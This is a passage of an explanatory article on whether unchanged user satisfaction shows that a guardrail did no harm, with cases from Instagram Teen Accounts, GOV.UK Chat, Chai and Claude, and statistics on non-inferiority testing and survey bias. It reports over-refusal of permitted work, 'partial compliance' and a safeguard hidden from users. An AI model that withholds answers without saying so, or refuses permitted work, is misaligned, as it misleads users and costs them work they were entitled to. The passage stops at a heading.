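# User satisfaction surveys as evidence that a safety intervention did no harm

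## The claim that a guardrail did no harm because users are satisfied

Companies and public bodies that run AI systems and online platforms often add guardrails, which are restrictions meant to prevent harm. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, or a social network may stop strangers from messaging a thirteen-year-old. A guardrail can also harm users by withholding an answer they needed or making them spend time looking elsewhere, so whoever adds one has reason to ask how much harm it does. The most readily available evidence is often a satisfaction measure, which is any record of how users say they feel about a product, such as a survey score, a star rating, or a thumbs up or down.

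The argument is that users are as satisfied as they were before the restriction, so the restriction did them no harm. Versions of it appear in debates over AI assistants, social media and recommender systems (the software that picks what each person sees next). Doctors have argued over a similar issue, the link between patients' satisfaction and limits on prescribing. People seldom state the argument in full. More often, a company reports a high approval figure alongside a new restriction and leaves readers to draw the conclusion, so it helps to check who answered which question.

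### Instagram's Teen Accounts

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and automatically moved users aged 13 to 17 into them. The accounts are private by default. They limit who can message a teenager, filter sensitive content, mute notifications overnight and show a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes. Anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen these settings. In April 2025, while adding further restrictions, Instagram described the accounts as "well-received". As evidence, it said that 97% of teens aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions and that 94% of US parents said the accounts would be helpful.

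The 94% comes from a poll that Meta paid the research firm Ipsos to run, and Ipsos' *Meta US Parents Survey* (2025) gives the full questionnaire. In February and March 2025, Ipsos surveyed 2,005 American parents online who had a child aged 13 to 17 and had heard of Instagram. It surveyed no teenagers. A third of the parents had not heard of Teen Accounts or were unsure whether they had, and 24% had no teen who used Instagram, as far as they knew. Ipsos therefore showed every parent a short summary of the accounts' "built-in protections", which mentioned no drawbacks, before asking, "How helpful do you think Instagram Teen Accounts are for parents?" In response, 52% chose "very helpful" and 42% "somewhat helpful". The other options were "not very" and "not at all" helpful, so parents who thought the accounts did a child some harm could not say so.

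In a question that came closer to asking about a drawback, Ipsos asked whether the accounts would make it easier or harder for parents to help their teens have positive experiences on Instagram, and 15% said harder. In its announcement, Instagram reported only the 85% who said easier. It is also somewhat unclear whom the sample represents. Ipsos (2025) wrote in its public memo that it had recruited the parents from a nationally representative sample, but wrote in its methodology note that the sample does not rely on a traditional population frame, the list of everyone eligible from which pollsters normally draw at random. The poll is evidence that most parents liked a favourable description of an idea that was new to many of them.

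A later poll relied even less on experience. In September 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked 1,000 parents, again for Meta, about new content settings modelled on the PG-13 film rating. This time 95% thought the settings "will be" helpful for parents. Ipsos had described them as upcoming changes, so no family had used them yet.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of how teenagers feel about the settings, although it looks stronger because it records what they did. These teenagers could not relax the settings on their own, and people mostly leave settings as they find them. Evidence from the US states' lawsuit against Meta suggests how much the default mattered. Michigan Public (2026) reported on an internal document showing that, at one point while Take a Break was optional, only 1.8% of teens used the feature, which prompts young users to pause. In late 2024 Meta made it the default on all teen accounts,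 and from then on teenagers who would never have sought it out could count among those who kept it. The low uptake does not prove that teenagers disliked the feature either, since some may not have found it. George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, testified that Quiet Mode, a similar feature, was hard to find in the app, as SBS reported.

In *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, Meta concedes that "Teens might not like these restrictions" but says it made the changes because they were right. This defence is more candid than claiming that the restrictions had no downside for teenagers, which Meta has not done. The concession also shows why parents' approval cannot substitute for teenagers' experience, since parents may approve of a restriction precisely because it takes away something their children want. This difference matters more now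 that the limits are tighter. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) sets out daily time limits that teens cannot turn off and default blocks at night. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, Greene (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, judged the agreement bad for all users, especially teens.

The parents' approval also didn't show whether the protections work. The campaign group Fairplay and its partners reviewed Instagram's teen safety features and found that fewer than one in five were fully functional, while 64% were either substantially ineffective or no longer existed. Meta disputes the report, but parents who had just read a summary of the features could not have known which side was right.

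### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website, has built an AI assistant designed to answer questions only from official guidance. *Output guardrails* (2024), a design record for the project, describes a guardrail that uses a separate call to a language model to check each answer after the assistant has generated it. If the check blocks something, a single message tells the user. The engineers noted that they would have to watch the rate of false positives, cases in which a guardrail blocks a request that its own rules would allow, because these would worsen the service "by constricting functionality".

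Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots with more than 10,000 users. Of the app users surveyed, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the assistant, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply. The team said the findings gave it the confidence to open up access, and Government Digital Service (2026) announced the launch in the GOV.UK app that May.

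The two percentages come from 45 survey responses, which cover about 7% of the 641 people given access in the app trial. If all 45 answered both questions, about 33 found the assistant useful and 29 were satisfied. The service ran this research on its own product. It did not claim that the guardrails did users no harm, and it did not rely on the survey alone. It also ran 99 timed usability tests in the web pilot and had people score more than a thousand question-and-answer pairs.

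Those other methods revealed problems that a satisfaction percentage would not have shown. The assistant fails to answer 12% of the questions within its scope, though some of those failures come from ambiguous wording rather than a guardrail. Users also liked a version that displays the answer as the model writes it, but the team cannot offer this without redesigning some of the guardrails, so the guardrails are responsible for part of the average wait of 10.7 seconds. Satisfaction did rise when the team simulated faster answers, which supports asking users about things they can notice for themselves.

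Users seem to find accuracy harder to notice. Government Digital Service (2024) received 157 survey responses in its first trial. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. The service has since raised its accuracy score from an earliest benchmark of 76% to 90%, and satisfaction stands at 64%. Users may not have noticed the improvement, or they may have noticed it and come to expect more. The later group may also have differed from the earlier one, or its 45 responses may have been too few to show a change. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

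### Instances from AI companies

Developers of AI chatbots rarely make this claim outright. The clearest example is an old paper from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk with chatbots that have invented personalities. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) argued that safety does not necessarily reduce users' enjoyment. They assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of a chatbot and counted how many returned to the app after 30 days. They took this retention as a good indication of the user's experience, although it measures behaviour rather than stated feelings.

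| Version of the chatbot | Safety score of replies | 30-day retention, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained on novels and other literature | 50.5% | – |
| Baseline with further training on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safer baseline, then trained on users' suggested edits, safe ones only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Safer baseline, then trained on all users' suggested edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
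| The same as the row above, with a filter that rejects unsafe text | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the claim, since the two versions differ only in the filter, and the filtered one kept more people. The third and fourth rows are evidence against it. The version with unsafe edits removed from its training data as a safety measure kept fewer people, although removing them also meant training on less data. Each gap is about seven points. Lu and colleagues give neither the number of users nor a margin of error. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same app, reported errors of about 4.5 points on gains in 30-day retention. If the errors in the moderation study were similar, a seven-point gap between two groups is not far outside the noise.

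Microsoft used figures in a similar way in February 2023, when it limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five turns because long sessions had produced strange answers. A turn is one question and one reply. According to Search Engine Journal, the company said that 71% of users had given the answers a thumbs up and that most users found what they needed within five turns. The ratings were collected before the limit, so they cannot measure its effect. The second figure doesn't show how the limit affected the users who wanted more than five turns. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days, according to My TechDecisions.

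More recently, AI companies have tended to cite how often a guardrail fires, or graders' scores for how helpful the answers are. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a cut of about 85% in the biology requests that Claude Fable 5 hands to a weaker model. A count like this doesn't measure how much each blocked person lost, but it does focus on the requests where the guardrail fires or would have fired, while a product's average satisfaction score mixes those with all the others.

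### Kinds of guardrail and kinds of satisfaction measure

Guardrails differ in how visible the restriction is to the user. A refusal openly declines the request, as GOV.UK Chat's standard message does. Partial compliance seems cooperative but leaves out the specifics without telling the user. Zheng, Hu and colleagues define partial compliance in *Let Them Down Easy!* as general information without actionable details. For example, someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix might get a sound paragraph about ventilation but no list of chemicals. In a fallback, the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model, which answers as well as it can.

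An invisible restriction is any guardrail that changes the answer without notifying the user. Partial compliance is a common form. Another was a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 against some AI-development work. Anthropic at first hid it, then apologized and agreed to make it visible (Fortune, 2026). Exclusion restricts people instead of requests by keeping a group away from a product or feature. Instagram, for example, stops under-16s from broadcasting live without a parent's permission.

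The measures also differ, mainly in what the person is judging. A follow-up survey asks about the product as a whole, and the respondent may have encountered the guardrail once in fifty requests or never. A thumbs-up or star rating applies to a single answer, but only when someone chooses to give one. Some researchers instead use choices between two answers, such as those on the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors see two models' replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Pasch (2025) used nearly 50,000 of these comparisons to study refusals. Seeing an alternative helps people judge an answer, but ordinary users see only the answer that the guardrail let through and have to imagine the other.

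Retention, viewing time and the share of people who keep a default setting measure behavior rather than satisfaction, although companies cite them alongside satisfaction measures. People stay with a product for many reasons, including habit and the lack of an alternative.

### Three meanings of "no harm"

The claim that a guardrail did no harm can mean that the product is as useful as before. It can also mean that users' lives are no worse, whatever they think of the product, or that no one else was harmed, including people who have never opened the app.

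Suppose a night-time block locks a fifteen-year-old girl out of Instagram at ten in the evening, just as she is sending a classmate her notes for a test. The app becomes less useful to her, but she goes to bed an hour earlier, which may improve her welfare. The block also harms the classmate, who sits the test without the notes. If someone asks the girl the next day how satisfied she is with Instagram, she has to combine her own gains and losses into a single number, which may not reflect the classmate's loss at all. Meta says that teens who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another", and if she does that, she loses the extra sleep too.

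Because the meanings differ, the same figure can look like good or bad news. Volichenko also testified that switching the safety features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. That is bad for a company that sells advertising. It could be good for a teenager who wanted to use the app less, but bad for one who relied on it to see friends.

Chai's results also show that enjoyment and welfare can differ. Lu and colleagues sorted safe from unsafe training text with a tool whose categories they list as hate, sexual content and violence. The list does not include self-harm. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has since reported that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in what they wrote. A chatbot can score as safer on the paper's scale, and keep more of its users, while a serious danger to some of them remains unchanged.

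### The argument in four premises

Satisfaction evidence is appealing partly because it is quick to collect. Ipsos surveyed 2,005 parents in eight days, while the GOV.UK team needed 30 hours of video interviews and observation to follow 15 diarists. The better reason to use satisfaction evidence is that it lets users judge what they have lost. A company that makes that judgment itself is assessing its own decision, and it may care about different things than its users do.

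Companies do not always accept that judgment when it goes against them. YouTube, for example, defends demoting "borderline" videos partly by citing surveys in which few viewers find them satisfying. Yet in the same article it says it would not want to recommend flat-earth videos even to someone who was very satisfied by them. That policy may well be right, but viewers' satisfaction is not the reason for it if it could not have changed the decision.

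Set out in full, the argument begins with an observation, that satisfaction did not fall after the guardrail came in, and concludes that the guardrail did users no harm. Four premises have to hold in between:

1. The survey could have detected a loss that matters.
2. Those who answered stand for everyone affected.
3. Users could tell what the guardrail withheld.
4. Ratings follow benefit.

Even the opening observation needs a comparison, either with the same product before the change or with users who did not get the guardrail. Chai had comparison groups. The Teen Accounts poll and the GOV.UK survey had none for their guardrails, so they measured approval at one moment and cannot show that it did not fall.

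The first premise is about the survey itself. With 45 responses, a result of 64% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in each direction, so the survey could miss a sizeable loss. Collecting more responses would not fix every weakness. Parents cannot report harm on a question whose lowest answer is "not at all helpful", however many of them reply. Irvine and colleagues found that very few messages on Chai's app receive one star, and on an app like that, most ratings are near the top of the scale whatever happens.

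Second, the people surveyed may not be the people the guardrail affected. Meta's restrictions apply to teenagers, but Ipsos polled their parents. Anyone who quit a product because of a guardrail is also unlikely to be surveyed. Retention is a better measure here because it counts every new user, including those who left.

The third premise is hardest to satisfy when users can't see the restriction. A person who receives only part of an answer may think it is complete and rate it accordingly. Trust in the source makes this worse. In early tests of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service (2024) found that some users thought the answers could not be inaccurate because they came from GOV.UK, and others were sure they would spot any mistake.

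The fourth premise is separate from the third because someone can see exactly what they received and still rate it for its speed or friendly tone. It also depends more than the other premises on what the speaker means by "no harm", since ratings might follow usefulness closely but barely reflect welfare.

If a premise fails, the survey cannot show whether the guardrail did harm. Ratings can overstate harm as well as understate it, since people annoyed by a refusal may give a low rating to a product that still does everything they need. None of the four premises connects users' ratings to effects on people who do not use the product. When a model will not help with professional drug development, patients who might have received the drug also lose out, and a survey of the model's users will not include them.

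## What an unchanged average score can rule out

If users give a product the same average rating with a guardrail as without it, the guardrail may not have reduced their satisfaction, or the survey may have been too small to detect the reduction. Suppose a company switches a guardrail on for 100 randomly chosen users, leaves it off for another 100, and asks everyone to rate the product from one to five. Both groups average 4.2, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The best estimate of the loss is zero, but another 200 users would have produced slightly different averages. The company therefore also needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference 95% of the time. Here it runs from a loss of 0.28 points to a gain of 0.28. The average would fall by 0.28 if 28% of users each rated the product one point lower and the rest didn't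 change their ratings, so the company could truthfully report "no significant difference" even if the guardrail had made the product worse for more than a quarter of users.

A result can be nonsignificant because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. Researchers often confuse the two. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles that mentioned a nonsignificant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. None of the 599 stated how small an effect would have to be before it stopped mattering.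 Corporate announcements probably do no better, since these articles were written by trained researchers for peer review.

If a nonsignificant change in satisfaction is treated as evidence of no change, a company that wanted to find no change could do so by surveying fewer people. *Replication of null results* makes the same point about repeated experiments. If "success" only requires that neither study finds a significant effect, researchers can almost always achieve it by making the samples small enough.

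### How to show that a product is no worse

Drug regulators face the same problem when a company tests a new drug against an older one and the results look alike. Under US regulations since 1985, the report of such a trial should "assess the ability of the study to have detected a difference between treatments". This rule, which appears in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), closely matches the first premise of the satisfaction argument.

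The standard tool for showing that a new treatment is no worse than another is a non-inferiority trial. In an ordinary test, researchers start by assuming that the two treatments are equally good, and weak data leave that assumption in place. In a non-inferiority trial, they start by assuming that the new treatment is worse by at least a set amount, so they need data strong enough to rule out a loss that large. This amount is called the non-inferiority margin, and any smaller loss counts as "no worse".

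Researchers fix the margin before the trial. Afterwards they calculate the 95% confidence interval for the difference and conclude that the new treatment is no worse only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), whose consultation closed in May 2026, sets out the same procedure. The table applies it to a guardrail, with a margin of 0.05 points on a five-point scale and a standard deviation of 1.

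| Users in each group | Change in average rating | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −0.28 to +0.28 | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.03 to +0.03 | No worse, by this margin |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 | Worse, possibly by more than the margin |
| 100,000 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 | No worse by this margin, but measurably worse |

The first two rows have the same average change, but only the second supports a claim about harm. The results in the last row are consistent with each other, because the survey is large enough to show both that users lost something and that they lost less than the margin. The FDA guidance includes a case of this kind, in which a drug meets the non-inferiority standard although the trial shows it to be inferior. "No worse" in this technical sense therefore means "not worse by more than we agreed to accept", and a company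 that shortens it to "no harm" omits the important qualification that some loss was allowed.

Psychologists use a similar method. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting a bound on each side of zero, based on the smallest effect anyone would care about, and testing whether the data can exclude effects beyond both. For a guardrail, only the lower bound matters, because a rise in satisfaction is not a concern. Tomek and colleagues use a 90% interval for the two-sided version, while drug regulators generally ask for 95%, which is somewhat harder to satisfy.

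*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules Spotify uses when it gives a change to one random group of users and compares them with another. The change must not reduce certain measures, called "guardrail metrics", by more than a set threshold. The name has nothing to do with safety restrictions. For example, a team hoping to increase the minutes people spend on music might use a non-inferiority test to check that podcast listening does not drop too far. Spotify also runs "deterioration" tests, which look for a significant fall. A small experiment will usually fail a non-inferiority test, but it will usually pass a deterioration test even if users are losing something. A company that reports no significant change in satisfaction is reporting the result of a deterioration test, which is the easier one to pass.

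### Choosing the margin

The conclusion now depends on the margin, which statistics alone cannot determine. The FDA guidance gives an example from heart attack treatment. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, prevented about 2.6 deaths per 100 patients, and at least 2.1 after allowing for chance. Any new drug of this type was required to keep at least half of that lower figure, so a trial of one such drug, reteplase, had to rule out 1.05 extra deaths per 100 patients. It did, and the drug went on the market. The choice of half is debatable, but it is clear what the margin means and that patients would bear the loss.

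Even a margin that sounds as strict as 0.05 points on a satisfaction survey is hard to interpret until someone converts it into numbers of users. The average falls by 0.05 if 1.25% of users drop from the best rating, five, to the worst, one, while everyone else's rating stays the same. On a service with ten million users, that is 125,000 people. The average also falls by 0.05 if 5% of users lose one point each. Both outcomes count the same against the margin, though few of the people affected would consider them equal.

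Medical researchers, too, often fail to justify their margins. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a review of trial registrations, cites guidance from regulators and from the CONSORT reporting standards, which have an extension for non-inferiority trials. Under this guidance, researchers must set the margin while planning the trial and justify it from existing literature or clinical relevance. Another review, *Non-Inferiority Trials*, found that nearly all the published trials it covered stated a margin, but only half justified its size.

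In its draft, the European Medicines Agency rejects choosing a non-inferiority margin just because the available sample can meet it. If no trial of a feasible size can exclude a loss that matters, researchers should admit that they cannot show non-inferiority to the expected standard. They also should not choose the margin after seeing the results. The FDA considers a finding of non-inferiority insufficient if the trial was meant to show that a drug was better, failed to do so, and had a margin set only afterwards. Most companies that cite unchanged satisfaction have a similar problem, because surveys meant to track customers' mood seldom have a margin at all.

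The two regulators differ on whether a treatment's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA says they can, for instance if the drug has been shown to be safer. The European draft does not let researchers widen the margin at the planning stage on the basis of assumed advantages, and advises them to demonstrate those advantages in the trial. A guardrail's developer can always argue for a wider margin this way, because a guardrail is meant to provide an advantage other than satisfaction. A company could reasonably accept a loss of 0.1 points in return for far fewer dangerous answers, but it would then be claiming that the guardrail's benefits justify a loss in satisfaction, which is different from claiming that the guardrail did no harm.

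### Dilution

Many guardrails affect only a small share of users, and a survey of all users mixes their ratings with those of people who were unaffected. If a share *f* of users each lower their rating by *d* points, the average falls by *f* × *d*. For example, if 1% of users lower their rating by one point, the average falls by 0.01 points.

The number of people needed to detect the fall grows much faster than the fall shrinks. With two groups of equal size, each needs about

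15.7 × SD² / (*f* × *d*)²

people, where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is real, and the 2 to the fact that both averages are uncertain. Because *f* is squared, a guardrail that affects a tenth as many users requires a hundred times as many survey responses. The same formula gives the size of a non-inferiority trial for a guardrail that truly costs nothing, with the margin in place of *f* × *d*.

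The next table assumes a standard deviation of 1 and a loss of one point for each affected user. The 5% and 0.03% come from safeguards on Claude Fable 5, where they are shares of sessions and of traffic, not of users. The last column shows how many people a company would have to include to find 16 affected users in each group, the number the formula requires when only affected users are compared.

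| Share of users affected | Fall in the average | Needed per group if everyone counts | Needed per group to find 16 affected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 6,300 | 320 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 157,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.03% | 0.0003 | 174 million | 53,000 |

Sixteen is slightly too low, because the formula is less exact for small groups, and a careful researcher would want more. Even so, in the last row, the company can learn more from 32 of the right people than from 300 million people in general.

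Engineers who run online experiments call this triggered analysis. A user "triggers" when the change would alter what that user gets. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes the usual calculation, which is to estimate the effect by comparing triggered users in the two groups, then multiply it by the share of users who trigger. This estimates the effect on the whole population more precisely than comparing all users directly. A company that works this way knows both the loss per affected user and the average loss across all users, so it has no technical reason to publish only the average. It must, however, be able to identify which users in the comparison group the guardrail would have affected.

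Finding all of them can take a lot of work. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) proposes checking only a sample of observations. Sampling introduces bias, but simulations suggested that checking 0.1% of observations was enough to remove nearly all of it. In a test on real data, the method reduced the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, by 36%. Matching that reduction by collecting more data would take about two and a half times as many responses.

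A company must also decide whether to compare affected requests or affected people. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) favours comparing people and counting everything they do in the study period once they have triggered the change, because a change can have effects beyond the session in which it occurs. This seems right for guardrails. Someone whose chatbot refuses a question about her medication on Monday may not ask a similar one on Thursday, and a comparison of affected requests would miss that effect.

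Including unaffected users is sometimes justified. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out that a team may not know who would qualify for a change, and that in a small experiment, people whose responses vary little can help make the estimate more precise. These are reasons to accept dilution when estimating an average, but a small average loss can still mean a large loss for the users who are affected.

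### Ceilings, floors and the spread of ratings

Even a large, well-targeted survey can miss a loss if the scale has no room to show it. A ceiling effect occurs when many people already give the highest rating, so the scale cannot distinguish a product they like from one they love. For example, a pharmacist might give a chatbot five stars out of five when she would rate it higher if she could. If a guardrail then removes the dosage details that made it so useful to her, she may like it less but still give it five stars, and the survey will record no change. At the bottom of the scale, someone who has already given one star cannot give a lower rating if the product gets worse.

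Ratings clustered near the maximum can make some changes easier to detect. If almost everyone gives five stars, the standard deviation is small, so the formula above calls for fewer people. Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the required number to a quarter. Such a survey is good at detecting users who become furious but poor at detecting those who go from delighted to content.

Companies make the problem worse when they reduce a scale to the percentage of people who are satisfied. The European Medicines Agency similarly advises against using a continuous measure to split patients into those who responded and those who did not in trials that compare two treatments, because this makes real differences harder to see. In the Teen Accounts poll, the headline would still have been 94% if every parent who answered "very helpful" had answered "somewhat helpful".

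Publishing the share of users who chose each rating sometimes reveals harm with fewer responses than the average needs. Suppose that 2% of users give one star without the guardrail, and that the guardrail causes another 1.25% to give one star instead of five. The average falls by 0.05, which takes about 6,300 people per group to detect if the standard deviation is 1. The share of one-star ratings rises from 2% to 3.25%, which takes about 2,600 per group. This advantage depends on the kind of harm. If the guardrail instead moved 5% of users from five stars to four, the average would fall by the same amount, but the share of one-star ratings would not change. It therefore makes sense to report both the average and the share of each rating.

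The average for the worst-off group also matters, provided the company names the groups before it sees the results. In any large survey, some group will look badly off by chance. For a guardrail on biology questions, the company might name biologists, nurses and students, and conclude that the guardrail does no worse only if every group passes its own non-inferiority test. Schultzberg and colleagues work out the statistics of such a rule. Because every test must pass, the company doesn't need to make each one stricter to guard against a lucky result. But a harmless guardrail has several chances to fail. With five independent groups and an 80% chance of passing in each, it would pass all five only about a third of the time. To raise the overall chance to at least 80%, the company could aim for 96% in each group, which takes about 75% more people per group. Small professions may not have enough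 users for that.

### The reply that platforms have millions of ratings

A large platform can largely overcome the problem of sample size. With a million independent ratings in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the confidence interval extends less than 0.003 points either side of the estimate. If the observed difference is zero, that easily rules out an average loss of 0.01 points, which is what 1% of users losing one point each would cause. But about 700 of the million users could still have gone from five stars to one, and the estimate is far less precise than the 0.03% case requires. The ratings also have to come from different people, because twenty ratings each from 50,000 enthusiasts contain much less information than one rating each from a million users.

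Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not bias, which pushes every rating or every sample in the same direction. Suppose a company adds a guardrail in the same week that it makes its chatbot faster. The guardrail lowers the average by 0.05 and the extra speed raises it by 0.05, so a comparison of the weeks before and after shows no change, with a tiny margin of error. Assigning the guardrail to users at random removes this bias but not others. If 30% of users tap five stars just to close the pop-up, a true loss of 0.05 will appear as 0.035, however many ratings the company collects.

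Flaws like this are especially dangerous when the aim is to show that nothing got worse. According to the FDA guidance, a sloppy trial meant to show that a drug is better will tend to fail, because poor measurement and patient dropout make the groups look more alike. In a non-inferiority trial, the same effect can produce a false success. A bad survey therefore helps a company that wants to show a guardrail did no harm, even if nobody designed it badly on purpose.

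Drug researchers ask whether a trial had "assay sensitivity", the ability to show a difference if there was one. The European Medicines Agency considers adding a third group that receives a placebo the best way to check, although it is often hard to justify giving sick people a placebo when an effective drug exists. A chatbot company could run a milder version by briefly giving a few users an assistant that leaves out useful details at a known rate. If their satisfaction did not fall, steady satisfaction under the guardrail would be very weak evidence that it did no harm. The GOV.UK Chat team's test of simulated faster answers was part of such a check, but it covered only speed, not whether users would rate the assistant lower for incomplete answers.

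## Who is missing from the survey

The second premise of the satisfaction argument is that the people who answered the survey represent everyone affected. If respondents differ from everyone else, the results have an error that survey researchers call nonresponse bias, which can occur even with a million ratings. Affected users may ignore the survey, may have already left the product, or may have been shut out by the guardrail itself. Some of the people the guardrail harms were never users.

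### Users who do not answer

Suppose that 10% of a product's users answer a survey and rate it 4.2 out of five on average. The average across all users could be as low as 1.32 (0.1 × 4.2 + 0.9 × 1), if everyone else would have given it one star, or as high as 4.92, if everyone else would have given it five. These are worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the users who didn't answer. To rule out an average loss of more than 0.05 points without such assumptions, a company comparing users with and without a guardrail would need answers from 98.75% of each group, even if the respondents in both groups gave identical ratings.

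If 29 of the 45 respondents in the GOV.UK Chat app trial were satisfied, the share among all 641 people with access could be anything from 4.5% to 97.5%, depending on how the other 596 would have answered. Some of those 596 may never have opened the assistant and so had no opinion of it.

The error in a survey's average equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the gap between their average and that of the respondents. With a 10% response rate and a gap of 0.3 points, the error is 0.27 points. With a 60% response rate and a gap of one point, the error is 0.4 points, so the response rate alone does not show how accurate a survey is.

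A company can also reply that contented users answered more often than discontented ones even before the guardrail. The averages before and after it would then be too high by the same amount, and the change between them would still be correct. This is true as long as the guardrail doesn't change who answers. But it can, because a blocked request gives some people a reason to complain and others a reason to stop caring about the product. The table shows what can happen with 1,000 users who all rate a product 4.2 at first. A guardrail then lowers the rating of 100 of them to 2, and 10% of the other 900 answer the survey.

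| Share of affected users who answer | Responses | Average rating | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4.08 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 100 | 3.98 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 120 | 3.65 | 0.55 |

The true fall is 0.22 in every row. If affected users lose interest, the survey understates the harm by almost half. If they are angry enough to answer three times as often as everyone else, the survey shows more than twice the true harm.

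Volunteered complaints, such as app-store reviews and forum posts, are especially prone to this kind of exaggeration. In August 2025, OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT as part of an upgrade. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of protests from users, some of whom thought of the model as a friend. The protests are good evidence that some people felt a serious loss, but they can't show how common that feeling was, because nobody knows how many users were content or indifferent and posted nothing.

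The mix of people who respond can also change over time for reasons unrelated to any guardrail. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one possible explanation for a trend in users' feedback on the AI assistant Claude.

### Answers meant to please

Some people answer the survey but withhold their criticism. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured how much people favour a technology because they think the interviewer made it. The researchers interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, of whom 250 drove auto rickshaws and 200 studied at an elite scientific institute.

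In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 of the men the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and told them one phone used her new video player. Of these men, 103 preferred the video on that phone, 41 preferred the other, and 56 said they looked the same. The preference was strongest when a foreign interviewer questioned rickshaw drivers through a translator. In that group, 35 men chose the phone said to have her player and seven chose the other.

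In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer did not link herself to either phone, four of 50 drivers preferred the worse video. When the foreign interviewer said that the worse one used her player, 27 of 50 preferred it. Students were harder to sway, but the number who chose the worse video rose from one of 50 to ten of 50.

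Many of the men gave detailed reasons. One student praised the frame rate of one video, although the two videos were identical. Dell and colleagues concluded that participants seemed to believe what they said, so a company could not expect to find the problem by reading users' comments.

Politeness probably inflates ratings much less when people respond in an app than when they answer an interviewer. It also doesn't distort a before-and-after comparison if people are equally polite both times. The risk is greater when a company announces a new protection and then asks users about it, or when its own staff do the interviews. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the design and to ask for facts instead of opinions. They cite earlier research in Indonesian health centres, where patients' reluctance to criticise made it hard for government workers to collect useful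 satisfaction data. For a guardrail, a factual question might be "Did you have to look for this answer somewhere else?"

### Users who left

The 100 affected users in the earlier example might stop using the product instead of staying to complain. Suppose everyone who remains answers the survey, so there is no ordinary nonresponse.

| Affected users who leave | Users left to survey | Average rating |
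|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.98 |
| 80 | 920 | 4.15 |
| 100 | 900 | 4.20 |

If all 100 leave, the survey average stays at 4.20. If 80 leave, it appears to fall by just under 0.05 points, which is within the margin used in the earlier examples, although the guardrail actually lowered the average by 0.22. A harsh restriction that drives people away can therefore look better in the survey than a mild one that only annoys them.

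The average can even rise. Suppose the 100 users had rated the product 3.5 from the start, while the other 900 rated it 4.28. When the 100 leave, the average rises from 4.20 to 4.28, and the company could truthfully announce that satisfaction improved after it introduced the guardrail.

Assigning the guardrail to users at random does not stop the survey from missing people who left because of it, but it does make their absence easy to see, since the extra departures occur in only one of the two groups. If each group starts with 1,000 people, and 1,000 remain without the guardrail but only 900 with it, the missing 100 are evidence of harm even though both groups have an average satisfaction score of 4.20. A company that publishes a satisfaction score should therefore also publish how many people in each group remained to be surveyed.

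*Large Language Lovers* (2026) studied people in relationships with AI companions, which are chatbots that their users treat as friends or partners. Many disliked the guardrails they met after OpenAI released GPT-5, and some "ported" their companions to other companies' models. Users who leave may lose little more than the time this takes, or they may never recreate what they had. A survey of the users who stayed with OpenAI would not measure either outcome.

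### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

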